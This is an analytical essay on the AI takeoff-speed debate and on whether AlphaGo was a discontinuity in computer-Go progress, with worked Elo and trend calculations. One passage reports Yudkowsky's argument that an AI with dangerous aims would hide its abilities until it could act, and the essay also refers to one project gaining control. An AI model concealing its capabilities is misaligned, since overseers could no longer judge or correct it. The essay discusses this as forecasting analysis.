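# Whether AlphaGo, AlphaZero and GPT-3 counted as discontinuous AI progress

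## What counts as a discontinuity, and why it matters to the takeoff debate

AI "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about whether it will be continuous or discontinuous. In a continuous takeoff, which can still be fast, slightly weaker systems change the world a great deal before the most powerful systems exist. In a discontinuous takeoff, one advance or one project jumps far ahead of everything before it. People in the field call the extreme case "foom".

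Nobody can observe a takeoff in advance, so both camps have argued from smaller events. Between 2016 and 2021 they kept returning to a few systems: AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016; its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned by playing against themselves; and GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. Some people saw these systems as sudden jumps, while others saw them as points on curves that had been rising for years. Which view is right depends on facts about the systems, but also on how one defines a jump and which curve one draws.

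### Two views of takeoff

The argument goes back to a 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventors building on one another's work over decades. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from human-like to superintelligent in between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later became the main defender of the gradual view, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

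*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018) bases its case for a slow takeoff on two premises. First, it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. Second, a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would itself transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power. The profit motive strengthens the argument. If a project can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone could have spent half as much on an AI capable of transforming it, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

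Christiano also proposed a test that counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and doubling in four would require growth of about 19% a year. The word "slow" is unfortunate, because Christiano expected the whole process to take only a few years, with governments and companies struggling to keep up. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for those lasting months or years, so Christiano's slow takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

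Past economic growth mostly passes a general version of the test. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technology for clues about AI, looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found exceptions only before 3000 BC, so the Industrial Revolution was not one.

A weakness of the test is that it can count a takeoff as fast even when AI output follows a smooth exponential. A reply to the post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* treats AI as a perfect substitute for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output is 1 unit and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of the total then starts when AI output equals human output, and the total goes from 2 units to 4. Four years before that doubling starts, AI output was 1/81 of a unit and the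 total was about 1.01. The total therefore almost doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling starts earlier, when AI output is half of human output, and the total goes from 1.5 units to 3. The total grew by only about 50% over the preceding four years, so the takeoff fails the test and counts as fast.

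So a smooth curve can produce what Christiano's test classes as a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky thinks the test measures the wrong thing anyway. In a written exchange about *Takeoff speeds* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he said he expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until the world abruptly ended. His reasons included that regulators and bureaucracies keep useful AI out of the economy, and that an AI with dangerous aims would hide its abilities until it could act on those aims. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* likewise argues that forecasters rely too much on world output.

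Yudkowsky's deeper objection is to Christiano's second premise. He grants that precursors always exist. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, was almost critical an hour before it went critical, and the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer. But those prototypes did not fly at all, rather than flying 80% slower. He argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact.

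Yudkowsky expects AI to reach a threshold beyond which capability rises very fast, and AI that improves AI is one way to reach it. Christiano answers that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the neutron multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission in a reactor sets off. A chain reaction dies out at 0.999 but keeps growing at 1.001 until something stops it. After 10,000 generations, the first has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 and the second has grown by about the same factor, though the two settings differ by only 0.2%. The mediocre version does come first in this example, but it gives very little warning of the rapid growth that follows.

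The other main piece of evidence is biological. Chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. Christiano answers that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those skills lay unused until humans stumbled on them, whereas AI developers will be looking for usefulness throughout and will make easy improvements as they find them. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to hire a sales department. Christiano's answer weakens the analogy, but it doesn't defeat Yudkowsky's rejoinder that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a modest change to a brain suited to a chimpanzee's life yielded a general ability to do things no ancestor had done, so there are designs in which a modest change can have that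 effect.

*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) separates the hypothesis that human-level general AI will emerge suddenly from the hypothesis that an explosion of progress will follow it. Christiano and Yudkowsky agree on more than their dispute suggests, and they differ mostly about what comes before very powerful AI. This difference has large practical consequences. If weaker systems come first and visibly change the world, people can test safety methods on them, and governments have a little time to react. The outcome then depends on many competing actors. If the jump is sudden, whoever makes it needs safety methods that work the first time, and one project may end up in control of everything.

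### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what one would have extrapolated from the past. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) The size of the jump is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. On that page, AI Impacts treated a jump of about ten years as large. In its later survey, it set ten years as the minimum for any discontinuity and a hundred years as the minimum for a large one.

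First steps from zero do not count as discontinuities. The number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production, which is infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate, but trivial. The exclusion is reasonable, but it leaves out cases that people like Yudkowsky care about, such as the first aircraft. AI Impacts answers that if a new ability really matters, it should also cause a jump in some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

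AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives a worked case. A technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. That is 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate, and since five years really did pass, the jump is 95 years. In general:

size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ (past progress per year) − (years since last value)

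Because of the subtraction, the formula gives zero if nothing improves for a century and then the whole century's expected progress arrives at once.

The rest of the calculation depends on the past rate of progress, which takes judgment to estimate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers chose a stretch of history for each data point, decided whether progress over it looked linear or exponential, leaning towards exponential when in doubt, and took the average rate between its first and last points. They did not recognise a new, faster trend after one surprising result, but normally did after two in a row. They called a discontinuity "robust" if, judging by eye, the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

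### How often technologies jump

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported what the group found when it applied this method to 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more. Behind all the jumps stood 63 distinct events:

- Ten produced robust jumps of more than a hundred years. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons.
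- Five produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years.
- The remaining 48 also departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the earlier record was too noisy, short or sparse for the departure to be very surprising.

The average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large robust jump, and such jumps made up about 14% of all the progress in the data. These figures probably overstate how much technology progresses in jumps, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. Grace treats the frequencies as an upper bound at best.

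Only two of the trends concerned AI. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition made no such jump with AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet labelling contest in 2012, though the earlier trend covered only two years. Grace remarks that two trends are not very many. The small number is part of why AlphaGo and its successors attracted so much argument. AI Impacts wrote that it would think jumps around AGI more likely if recent AI progress contained even one substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had already been trying to improve.

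Some of the historical cases look much like Yudkowsky's thresholds. Aircraft got faster year by year after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic nonstop until 1919, so the record for crossing speed didn't reflect that improvement. The first to make it flew about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner. Someone plotting the speed and range of aircraft, rather than only the crossing record, would have seen the jump coming. Fifteen of the historical trends also had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation in need of checking. If it holds, a jump is often the first sign of a faster trend, and the second and third data points after it deserve as much attention as the jump itself.

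### Ratings, prediction error and scaling laws

For game-playing programs the usual measure is the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will do against each other. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. For a lead of 230 Elo points, 10^(−230/400) is about 0.266, and 1/1.266 is about 0.79, so the stronger player should average about 0.79 per game. DeepMind equated 230 Elo points with one stone, a unit of Go strength of roughly one amateur rank. The Elo scale has no natural zero, so only differences between ratings are meaningful.

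Steady gains in Elo can look like a sudden jump in match results. If a program started 690 points below a champion and gained 230 a year, its expected score against the champion would be 2%, 7%, 21%, 50%, 79%, 93% and 98% in successive years. It would have little chance for two years, then go from underdog to heavy favourite within about three, even though its rate of improvement stayed the same. Match results can also make a small Elo lead look large. *truth from zero* (2017) points out that AlphaZero's 64–36 margin over the chess program Stockfish looked like a thrashing but amounted to only 100 points.

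Language models need a different measure. They learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and their "loss" measures how badly they do it. The loss on a test text is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, when the logarithms are natural, so it carries the same information. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both, but they do not change in proportion. Cutting the loss by 10%, from 3.0 to 2.7, cuts perplexity by about a quarter, from about 20 to about 15.

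A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates performance to training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), model size or the amount of data. In the simplest form, the loss is proportional to C^(−b), where C is compute and b is a small constant; many versions add a floor below which the loss cannot go. If b were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss by about 11%. The simplest form is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and a much larger model whose loss falls on that line is not surprising by this measure.

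Progress that follows a trend line may still be a surprise. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* argues that people can often predict how high a line will be in two years, but they usually want to know which height brings important consequences in the real world, and the line doesn't show that. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* makes the same point with a thought experiment in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 produces a minor paper about a benchmark, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society.

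### One advance, several sizes

An invented case shows how much these choices can change the result. The best program for a board game has a rating of 1,000 in year 0, 1,200 in year 10 and 1,600 in year 14. In year 15 a new program reaches 2,200, matching the human champion. Between years 10 and 14, the compute behind the best program grew a hundredfold and its budget grew tenfold, from $10,000 to $100,000. The new program used 1,000 times the compute of the year-14 program and cost $50 million.

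| Measure | Trend from | Horizontal axis | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Years 0–14 | Time | 13 years |
| Rating | Years 10–14 | Time | 5 years |
| Score against the champion, linear trend | Years 10–14 | Time | 67 years |
| Score against the champion, exponential trend | Years 10–14 | Time | 4 years |
| Rating | Years 10–14 | Compute | None: exactly on trend |
| Rating | Years 10–14 | Money | 480 points below trend |

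The first two rows differ only in where the trend begins. Programs gained about 43 points a year over the full 14 years, so a 600-point jump in one year equals 14 years of progress. Over the last four years they gained 100 points a year, so the same jump equals six years of progress and falls under the ten-year mark. The next two rows use the expected score against the champion, which went from 0.3% to 3% and then to 50%. The third figure is far above a straight line through the first two, but only slightly ahead of an exponential. The last two rows measure progress per tenfold increase in resources. Each tenfold increase in compute had been worth 200 points, and the new program used a thousand times more compute, so its 600-point gain matched the trend. Each tenfold increase in budget had been worth 400 points, and by that standard the gain was rather small for $50 million.

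In real cases, the size of a discontinuity also depends on the metric and the trend chosen. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 to 13 years ahead of the steeper, hyperbolic trend that warships had been following.

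No horizontal axis is right for every purpose. Plotting progress against time shows most directly how much warning the world gets. Plotting it against compute helps to separate better methods from bigger machines, but a result exactly on the compute trend can still surprise everyone if one laboratory suddenly uses a thousand times more compute. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Go in their 2021 exchange, Christiano said he would look at how fast Elo rose with time or with spending on research and development. He added that the hard part would be working out how progress depended on that spending as the field moved from a single programmer to a large team at DeepMind.

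## AlphaGo in 2015 and 2016 against the earlier trend in computer Go

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. For decades, the approach that had produced superhuman chess programs did not work well in Go. A chess program looks ahead through many possible continuations and scores the resulting positions with a formula, which can start from a simple total of the value of the remaining pieces. Looking ahead is harder in Go because a player has about 250 legal moves to choose from, compared with about 35 in chess. Nobody could write a good scoring formula for Go because the worth of a stone depends on the rest of the board.

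In October 2015 AlphaGo beat a professional on the full board without a head start, which no program had done before. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

Earlier Go programs got round the missing formula with Monte Carlo tree search. As Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto explained in *Go-bot, go* (2014), such a program judges a move by finishing the game with random moves for both sides, many thousands of times, and counting its wins. If it wins 73% of the random games after one move and 54% after another, the first move looks better. The program stores the positions it has tried in a tree and plays more games from the branches that look promising. It needs no knowledge of Go beyond the rules, although programmers got better results by steering the random moves towards sensible ones.

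AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind built them. The team first trained a policy network, which takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. It learned to predict the moves of strong human players in 160,000 games from KGS, an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, it predicted the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best result from other research groups.

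A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind adjusted it to win games rather than to imitate people. The adjusted copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which simulated 100,000 games before each move. A network that DeepMind had trained in 2014 only to imitate people had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

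The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind's first attempt failed because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to evaluate positions. The team then generated 30 million games of self-play and took a single position from each. The resulting network was nearly as accurate as playing games out with the self-trained policy network, and used 15,000 times less computation.

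During a game, the search repeatedly walks down the tree from the current position. At each step it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the probability that the policy network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose the constant of proportionality is 1. A move with P = 0.40 that the search has tried nine times gets a bonus of 0.04. A move with P = 0.10 that it has tried once gets 0.05, so the search tries the second move next if the two have about the same Q. The policy network's probabilities therefore guide the search most at the start, and the average results matter more as the search tries each move more often.

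When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages two evaluations of it. One is the value network's estimate, and the other is the result of a quick game played to the end by a small, crude policy that takes two millionths of a second to choose each move. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move that the search has tried most often. The version that used both evaluations won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one, but even the version without quick games was stronger than every other Go program.

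### The matches and the ratings

AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, from 5 to 9 October 2015. It won the five formal games 5–0 but the five faster, informal games only 3–2. In a tournament DeepMind ran between Go programs at five seconds a move, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games on a single machine. The table gives ratings and hardware from Silver and colleagues. CPUs are ordinary processors, and GPUs are graphics chips that run neural networks quickly. Amateur ranks start with the kyu grades, where a lower number is better, and continue up through the dan grades. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan.

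| Player | Hardware | Elo rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 | – |
| Fan Hui | – | 2,908 | 2 dan professional |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 | – |
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 1,929 | 6 dan amateur |
| Zen | 8 CPUs | 1,888 | 6 dan amateur |
| Pachi | 16 CPUs | 1,298 | 2 dan amateur |
| GNU Go | 1 CPU | 431 | 5 kyu |

The version that played Fan Hui ran on many machines. Its 232-point rating lead over him rests on just ten games, of which it won eight. DeepMind ignored the difference between slow and fast games when it calculated the ratings.

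Lee Sedol had won 18 international titles when he lost 4–1 to a later version of AlphaGo in March 2016. *AlphaGo*, a set of University of Alberta course notes, calls the program's 37th move in the second game "beyond human". It also highlights Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which won him that game. AlphaGo had estimated about a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, and seven moves later the program was in trouble. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) put Lee at around 3,500 on DeepMind's rating scale. A 4–1 score corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, so the March version may have played at about 3,740, although five games are far too few for a precise rating.

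### Thirty years of computer Go

Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. David Fotland, who wrote one of the leading programs, warned that the estimates from before programs joined the KGS Go server are poor, because programs seldom played in human tournaments and so had no ratings.

The Ing Challenge, a yearly contest that ran until 2000, provides one early record. Each year's best program played strong teenage trainees, who gave it a handicap of extra stones at the start. The handicap programs needed fell by a little under one stone a year, but unevenly. It dropped from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and at another point did not change for three years. Later ratings from the Go server KGS are more reliable. The program Zen gained close to one rank a year there between 2009 and 2013.

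Grace estimates that better hardware explains about half of this progress. Each doubling of computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, and less at higher levels. Most of the programs were each written by one or two people or by a university group.

The average of one stone a year spans at least one change of method. Nick Wedd's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* (computer-go.info), a record of games between people and programs, notes that faster processors did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006 because the programs had no good way to use them. In 2006, Monte Carlo tree search gave programs a way to use more processing power, by spreading their random games over many processors.

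By 2012 the best programs had reached 4 or 5 dan amateur. Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom helped write the program Fuego, reported in July 2014 that progress had slowed after the rapid gains of the first Monte Carlo years. When DeepMind tested Crazy Stone and Zen in 2015, the highest KGS rank either had reached was 6 dan. That is a gain of one or two ranks in three years, about half the long-run rate.

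### Christiano's estimate and its starting point

In a continuation of their 2021 exchange, Christiano told Yudkowsky that he was overestimating the jump. Programs had reached 4 or 5 dan in 2012, and DeepMind estimated that the version that beat Fan Hui four years later was 4 to 5 stones stronger. Christiano attributed one of those stones to using more hardware during play. The table supports this, since the many-machine version was 250 points stronger than the single-machine one, or 1.1 stones at 230 points per stone. He argued that the long-run trend would have produced four stones in four years, so AlphaGo was at most one stone ahead of the trend. He added that AlphaGo was already within one or two stones of the best humans, so the remaining step to Lee Sedol was not a big discontinuity either.

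The calculation counts the gap of 4 to 5 stones from a 2012 program, but DeepMind measured AlphaGo against the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, which had by then risen to 6 dan. AlphaGo was 1,211 points above it, or 5.3 stones. Adding the one or two ranks that programs had gained since 2012 gives a total gain of six to seven stones in a little under four years. AlphaGo was therefore about three stones ahead of the trend, or two after subtracting the gain from extra hardware.

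Christiano said that his first figures understated the jump because AlphaGo was a prototype that was still improving fast. His final estimate, which included the later versions that learned without human games, was about ten years ahead of schedule.

### Whether a stone is a fair measure

Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in stones. He thought Elo was the obvious unit, and worried that someone had searched in hindsight for a unit that made the result look predictable. Going from a 5 dan amateur to a 9 dan professional in four years seemed to him an enormous leap. He also questioned whether programs had played at 5 dan level in 2012 under normal conditions, or only under special ones such as fast games.

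Grace published the one-stone-a-year trend two years before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, so the suspicion of hindsight is the easiest to answer. Handicap matches also support the amateur ranks given to programs. Crazy Stone beat the former Japanese champion Yoshio Ishida in 2013 and another leading professional, Norimoto Yoda, in early 2014, with a four-stone handicap each time. The top programs still lost to top professionals with a three-stone handicap, according to the University of Alberta notes. Computer-go.info equates the highest professional grade with 9 dan amateur and counts a four-stone handicap as worth three and a half stones, which would make Crazy Stone about 5½ dan amateur.

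The conversion between stones and Elo is a bigger problem. Christiano used "stone" to mean a fixed number of Elo points, and DeepMind's figure was 230. But Grace's trend is in ranks and handicaps, so the two are comparable only if a rank is worth 230 points. DeepMind's tournament suggests that a rank was worth less at this level. GNU Go at 5 kyu and Crazy Stone at 6 dan were ten ranks and 1,498 points apart, or about 150 points a rank. This estimate is rough, because the programs' KGS versions may have differed from the ones DeepMind tested, but the handicap games also suggest a figure below 230. Four handicap stones, worth three free moves under DeepMind's rules, raised the ratings of Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi by between 458 and 597 points, or 150 to 200 points a move.

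If a rank equals only 150 points, AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone is eight ranks rather than five. The table shows how much the answer depends on such choices. Almost no time separates AlphaGo from the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, so that comparison leaves almost no elapsed time to subtract.

| Comparison | Size of the gap | Earlier rate per year | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-machine AlphaGo and Crazy Stone, 230 points a stone | 4.2 stones | 1 | about 4 |
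| Many-machine AlphaGo and Crazy Stone, 230 points a stone | 5.3 stones | 1 | about 5 |
| The same, 150 points a rank | 8.1 ranks | 1 | about 8 |
| The same, 230 points a stone, at the slower rate since 2012 | 5.3 stones | ½ | 10 to 11 |
| AlphaGo of March 2016 and Crazy Stone, 230 points a stone | 7.9 stones | 1 | 7 to 8 |
| Handicap needed against top professionals, early 2014 to March 2016 | 3.5 stones or a little more | 1 | about 2 |

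Most of these figures fall below the ten years that AI Impacts required for a discontinuity. The one that reaches ten years is based on the assumption that the slowdown after 2012 was the true trend. Only the last row doesn't use Elo ratings. It compares a program that needed four handicap stones with one that needed none, and it gives the smallest jump, but it relies on a handful of games against different professionals.

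Yudkowsky was right that handicap stones and Elo diverge at the highest levels of play. He would not have been shocked to learn that even a perfect player could not give Lee Sedol nine stones and win, so he was astonished to hear that a later version was eight stones stronger than AlphaGo. A 2026 match supports him, at least on handicaps used in actual play. In *Go Lives*, Lantz describes the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo taking a two-stone handicap against KataGo, a superhuman program, and winning 2–1. A lead of many hundreds of Elo points can therefore amount to very few stones. AlphaGo's progress looks smaller in handicap stones than in Elo, so Christiano, who used Elo, did not choose the unit most favorable to his case.

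### Effort, data and hardware

Brundage, a researcher who studied progress in AI, wrote before the Lee Sedol match that the earlier trend was the wrong comparison because it came from small teams using modest machines. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, some of them experts in computer Go, and far more hardware than any earlier Go program. By his reasoning, a fair comparison would first extrapolate the old trend to an effort of that size, and then measure how much of AlphaGo's lead remains.

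AlphaGo's rating depended heavily on its hardware. DeepMind tested it with different numbers of GPUs, and the one-GPU version was rated around 2,200. That was about 270 points, or a little over one stone, above Crazy Stone, though this version had two seconds a move and Crazy Stone had five. Brundage concluded that much of the gap came from hardware, and that nobody knew how much would remain on equal machines.

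Giving Crazy Stone more hardware, rather than giving AlphaGo less, closes less of the gap. If Crazy Stone had run on AlphaGo's 1,202 CPUs instead of its own 32, a little over five doublings, it would have gained about 520 points at Grace's figure of 100 points per doubling. That estimate is generous because the gains shrink at higher levels. Crazy Stone would still have been some 690 points behind, or three stones. Neither calculation is quite fair. The first takes away chips that AlphaGo's networks depend on, and the second leaves out AlphaGo's 176 GPUs, which Crazy Stone could not have used. Hardware at play time explains between two and four of the five stones.

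Training took more computing. The day after the announcement, Irpan, who had spent two semesters researching Monte Carlo tree search, added up the times in DeepMind's paper. The first policy network took three weeks, self-play took a day and the value network took a week, or about a month in total on 50 GPUs.

Data probably explains less. Brundage suspected that the 160,000 human games had helped, but said he had not checked what other programs learned from. Rival groups were also training networks on records of human games. AlphaGo's training set was not vastly larger than a person's experience, either. In a LessWrong discussion, *AlphaGo* (2016), one commenter estimated that a professional might see up to 20 million positions in ten years of study, compared with 29 million in the training set, though others thought 20 million was too high. AlphaGo stood out for the data it generated through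 self-play, and researchers could not have worked out how to use that data with more computing power alone.

The rival programs are Brundage's best evidence. One or two people at Facebook had built darkforest, a neural network program. When they added tree search, it gained two or three ranks in a few months and reached a solid 5 dan on KGS. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly also thanks to neural networks. So the new method was already improving programs from small projects while AlphaGo was still secret, and the gap between AlphaGo and its rivals was smaller than DeepMind's tournament suggested. In November 2016 a version called Deep Zen won one game out of three against Cho Chikun, one of the great Japanese professionals. This suggests that DeepMind reached professional strength about a year before Zen. Its lead may have been a little more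 than that, since Zen's developers had been able to read DeepMind's paper by then.

Brundage's adjustment for effort has a weakness, which he partly admits and Christiano also saw. No curve existed to show what 20 people should achieve, so a large enough allowance for effort could explain away any jump. Brundage concluded only that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend, and that whether it beat a properly adjusted trend "isn't obvious".

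### The method that stalled

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, raised the opposite objection to the trend line in 2021. Progress with pure tree search had stagnated, and five years after AlphaGo such programs still did not come near human champions. AlphaGo continued the line through the Monte Carlo programs' ratings only because a new method appeared. On this view, a long trend is made up of S-shaped curves, one for each method, that rise steeply and then level off, so continued progress depends on new methods arriving.

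The record supports this account of the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues had noticed the slowdown in 2014, before anyone had a reason to exaggerate or minimize AlphaGo's novelty. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog post from the week of the Lee Sedol match, observed that programs relying mainly on exact calculation had stayed far below professionals ten years after Monte Carlo methods were introduced. The years before 2006 also fit this account, because programs could not take advantage of faster processors until somebody found a new kind of search.

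The trend could still be useful to forecasters. By 2014 computer Go had already gone through one such change of method, and an average over three decades includes both the flat periods and the steep ones. Someone who predicted one stone a year was assuming that new ideas would keep appearing at about the usual rate, and in Go they did. Gwern's point is that the ratings didn't guarantee this. A forecaster in 2014 who wanted to know whether the next few years would be flat or steep had to look at what researchers were trying.

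In December 2014 DeepMind released a preprint about a network that predicted expert moves with 55% accuracy and played respectable Go without search. Another group had similar but weaker results at almost the same time. The obvious next step was to combine such a network with tree search, if anyone could make the network fast enough. Irpan therefore called AlphaGo very impressive but not surprising.

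Although AlphaGo's overall design was foreseeable a year ahead, the strength that self-play added surprised Irpan, who had expected all of the improvement to come from search. The policy network that DeepMind trained on human games was hardly more accurate than the one from 2014, yet after self-play it won 85% of its games against Pachi instead of 11%.

### Who was surprised, and when

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the sort of person who accepts Christiano's case for a slow takeoff also gets caught unprepared by AlphaGo. Such surprise doesn't measure the size of the jump, since even progress on trend can surprise people who misjudge how far away the goal is.

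DeepMind encouraged the idea that nobody had expected AlphaGo's success. The paper by Silver and colleagues says that a win over a professional had been thought at least a decade away, and cites three works for this. Two date from 2000 and 2002, so a prediction of "at least a decade" made in them would have been correct. The third is a 2014 article in *Wired*, which quotes Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. After his program beat Yoda in early 2014, Coulom guessed that machines would need another ten years to beat the best players without a head start. He was talking about players like Lee Sedol, so it was AlphaGo's win in March 2016, not the one in October 2015, that proved him wrong, eight years before the date he had guessed. Coulom also made his forecast before DeepMind's preprint of December 2014, and Irpan thought it unfair to quote him without saying so.

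Nick Bostrom made a similar forecast in *Superintelligence*, also in 2014, and based it explicitly on the trend. He wrote that programs had been gaining about one dan a year and at that rate might beat the world champion in about a decade. The rate was roughly right for the long run, though too high for the years just before. The forecast was wrong because it overestimated the gap between programs and the best humans. On computer-go.info's scale, where three professional grades equal one stone, a program of 5 or 6 dan was only three or four stones below the best humans. At one dan a year, programs would have closed that gap by 2017 or 2018, which would have made the forecast a year or two late instead of eight.

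According to Wei's *Notch one more for computers*, the *New York Times* suggested in July 1997 that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at Go. Computer-go.info rated the leading program at the end of that year, Handtalk, at roughly 6 kyu, 14 grades below the top professionals. At one grade a year, it would have caught up in 2011. That forecast would have been about four years too early, while the newspaper's was more than 80 years too late. The newspaper's error is evidence against its judgment, but doesn't show whether progress in Go was continuous.

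Brundage collected some more accurate forecasts. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, extended the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only a year out. Brundage points out that Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date had he made the forecast during the slowdown. The forecast was nearly right because a slow period and a fast one roughly cancelled out, so it doesn't prove that progress was smooth. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage that superhuman Go was at most five years away. This was after DeepMind's preprint but before anyone outside DeepMind knew of AlphaGo. At a gathering around the same time, game AI experts generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or others could speed up progress. Brundage knew of no careful survey of experts, so the famous forecast of a "decade" was the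 opinion of a few people who happened to be quoted.

The remaining forecasts came after hints of DeepMind's effort had begun to spread. Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) opened on the forecasting site on 22 December 2015, after Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had hinted at a breakthrough. The median forecast was around 30% until the Fan Hui result was announced in January, and then rose to 90%. The question was only about beating a professional within 2016, though people have cited it as a forecast about beating a top player. A 30% chance in a single year is also far from the view that Go was a decade away, since the same chance every year would mean an average wait of a little over three years.

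Yudkowsky's strongest claim about surprise is his 2021 recollection that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and that he had agreed with them. But on 8 March 2016, the day before the match, the crowd on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo 65%, a figure that had been fairly stable since early February, and Metaculus gave it 64%. Yudkowsky answered that these sites were open to everyone and that he had meant superforecasters, and he pointed to a comment by one of them, so the 20% remains unconfirmed as a group forecast. All of these people already knew that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui five months earlier, and they were judging how much stronger Lee was and how much AlphaGo had improved since then.

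Some forecasters did use a trend to predict the match against Lee. Brundage extrapolated from the relation between AlphaGo's rating and its number of GPUs to estimate that, with about five minutes of thinking per move, the program would play at roughly Lee's level. DeepMind was also improving the program in other ways, so he gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning. AlphaGo did win, but the version that played Lee had better networks as well as more time, so the result doesn't show whether his extrapolation alone was accurate.

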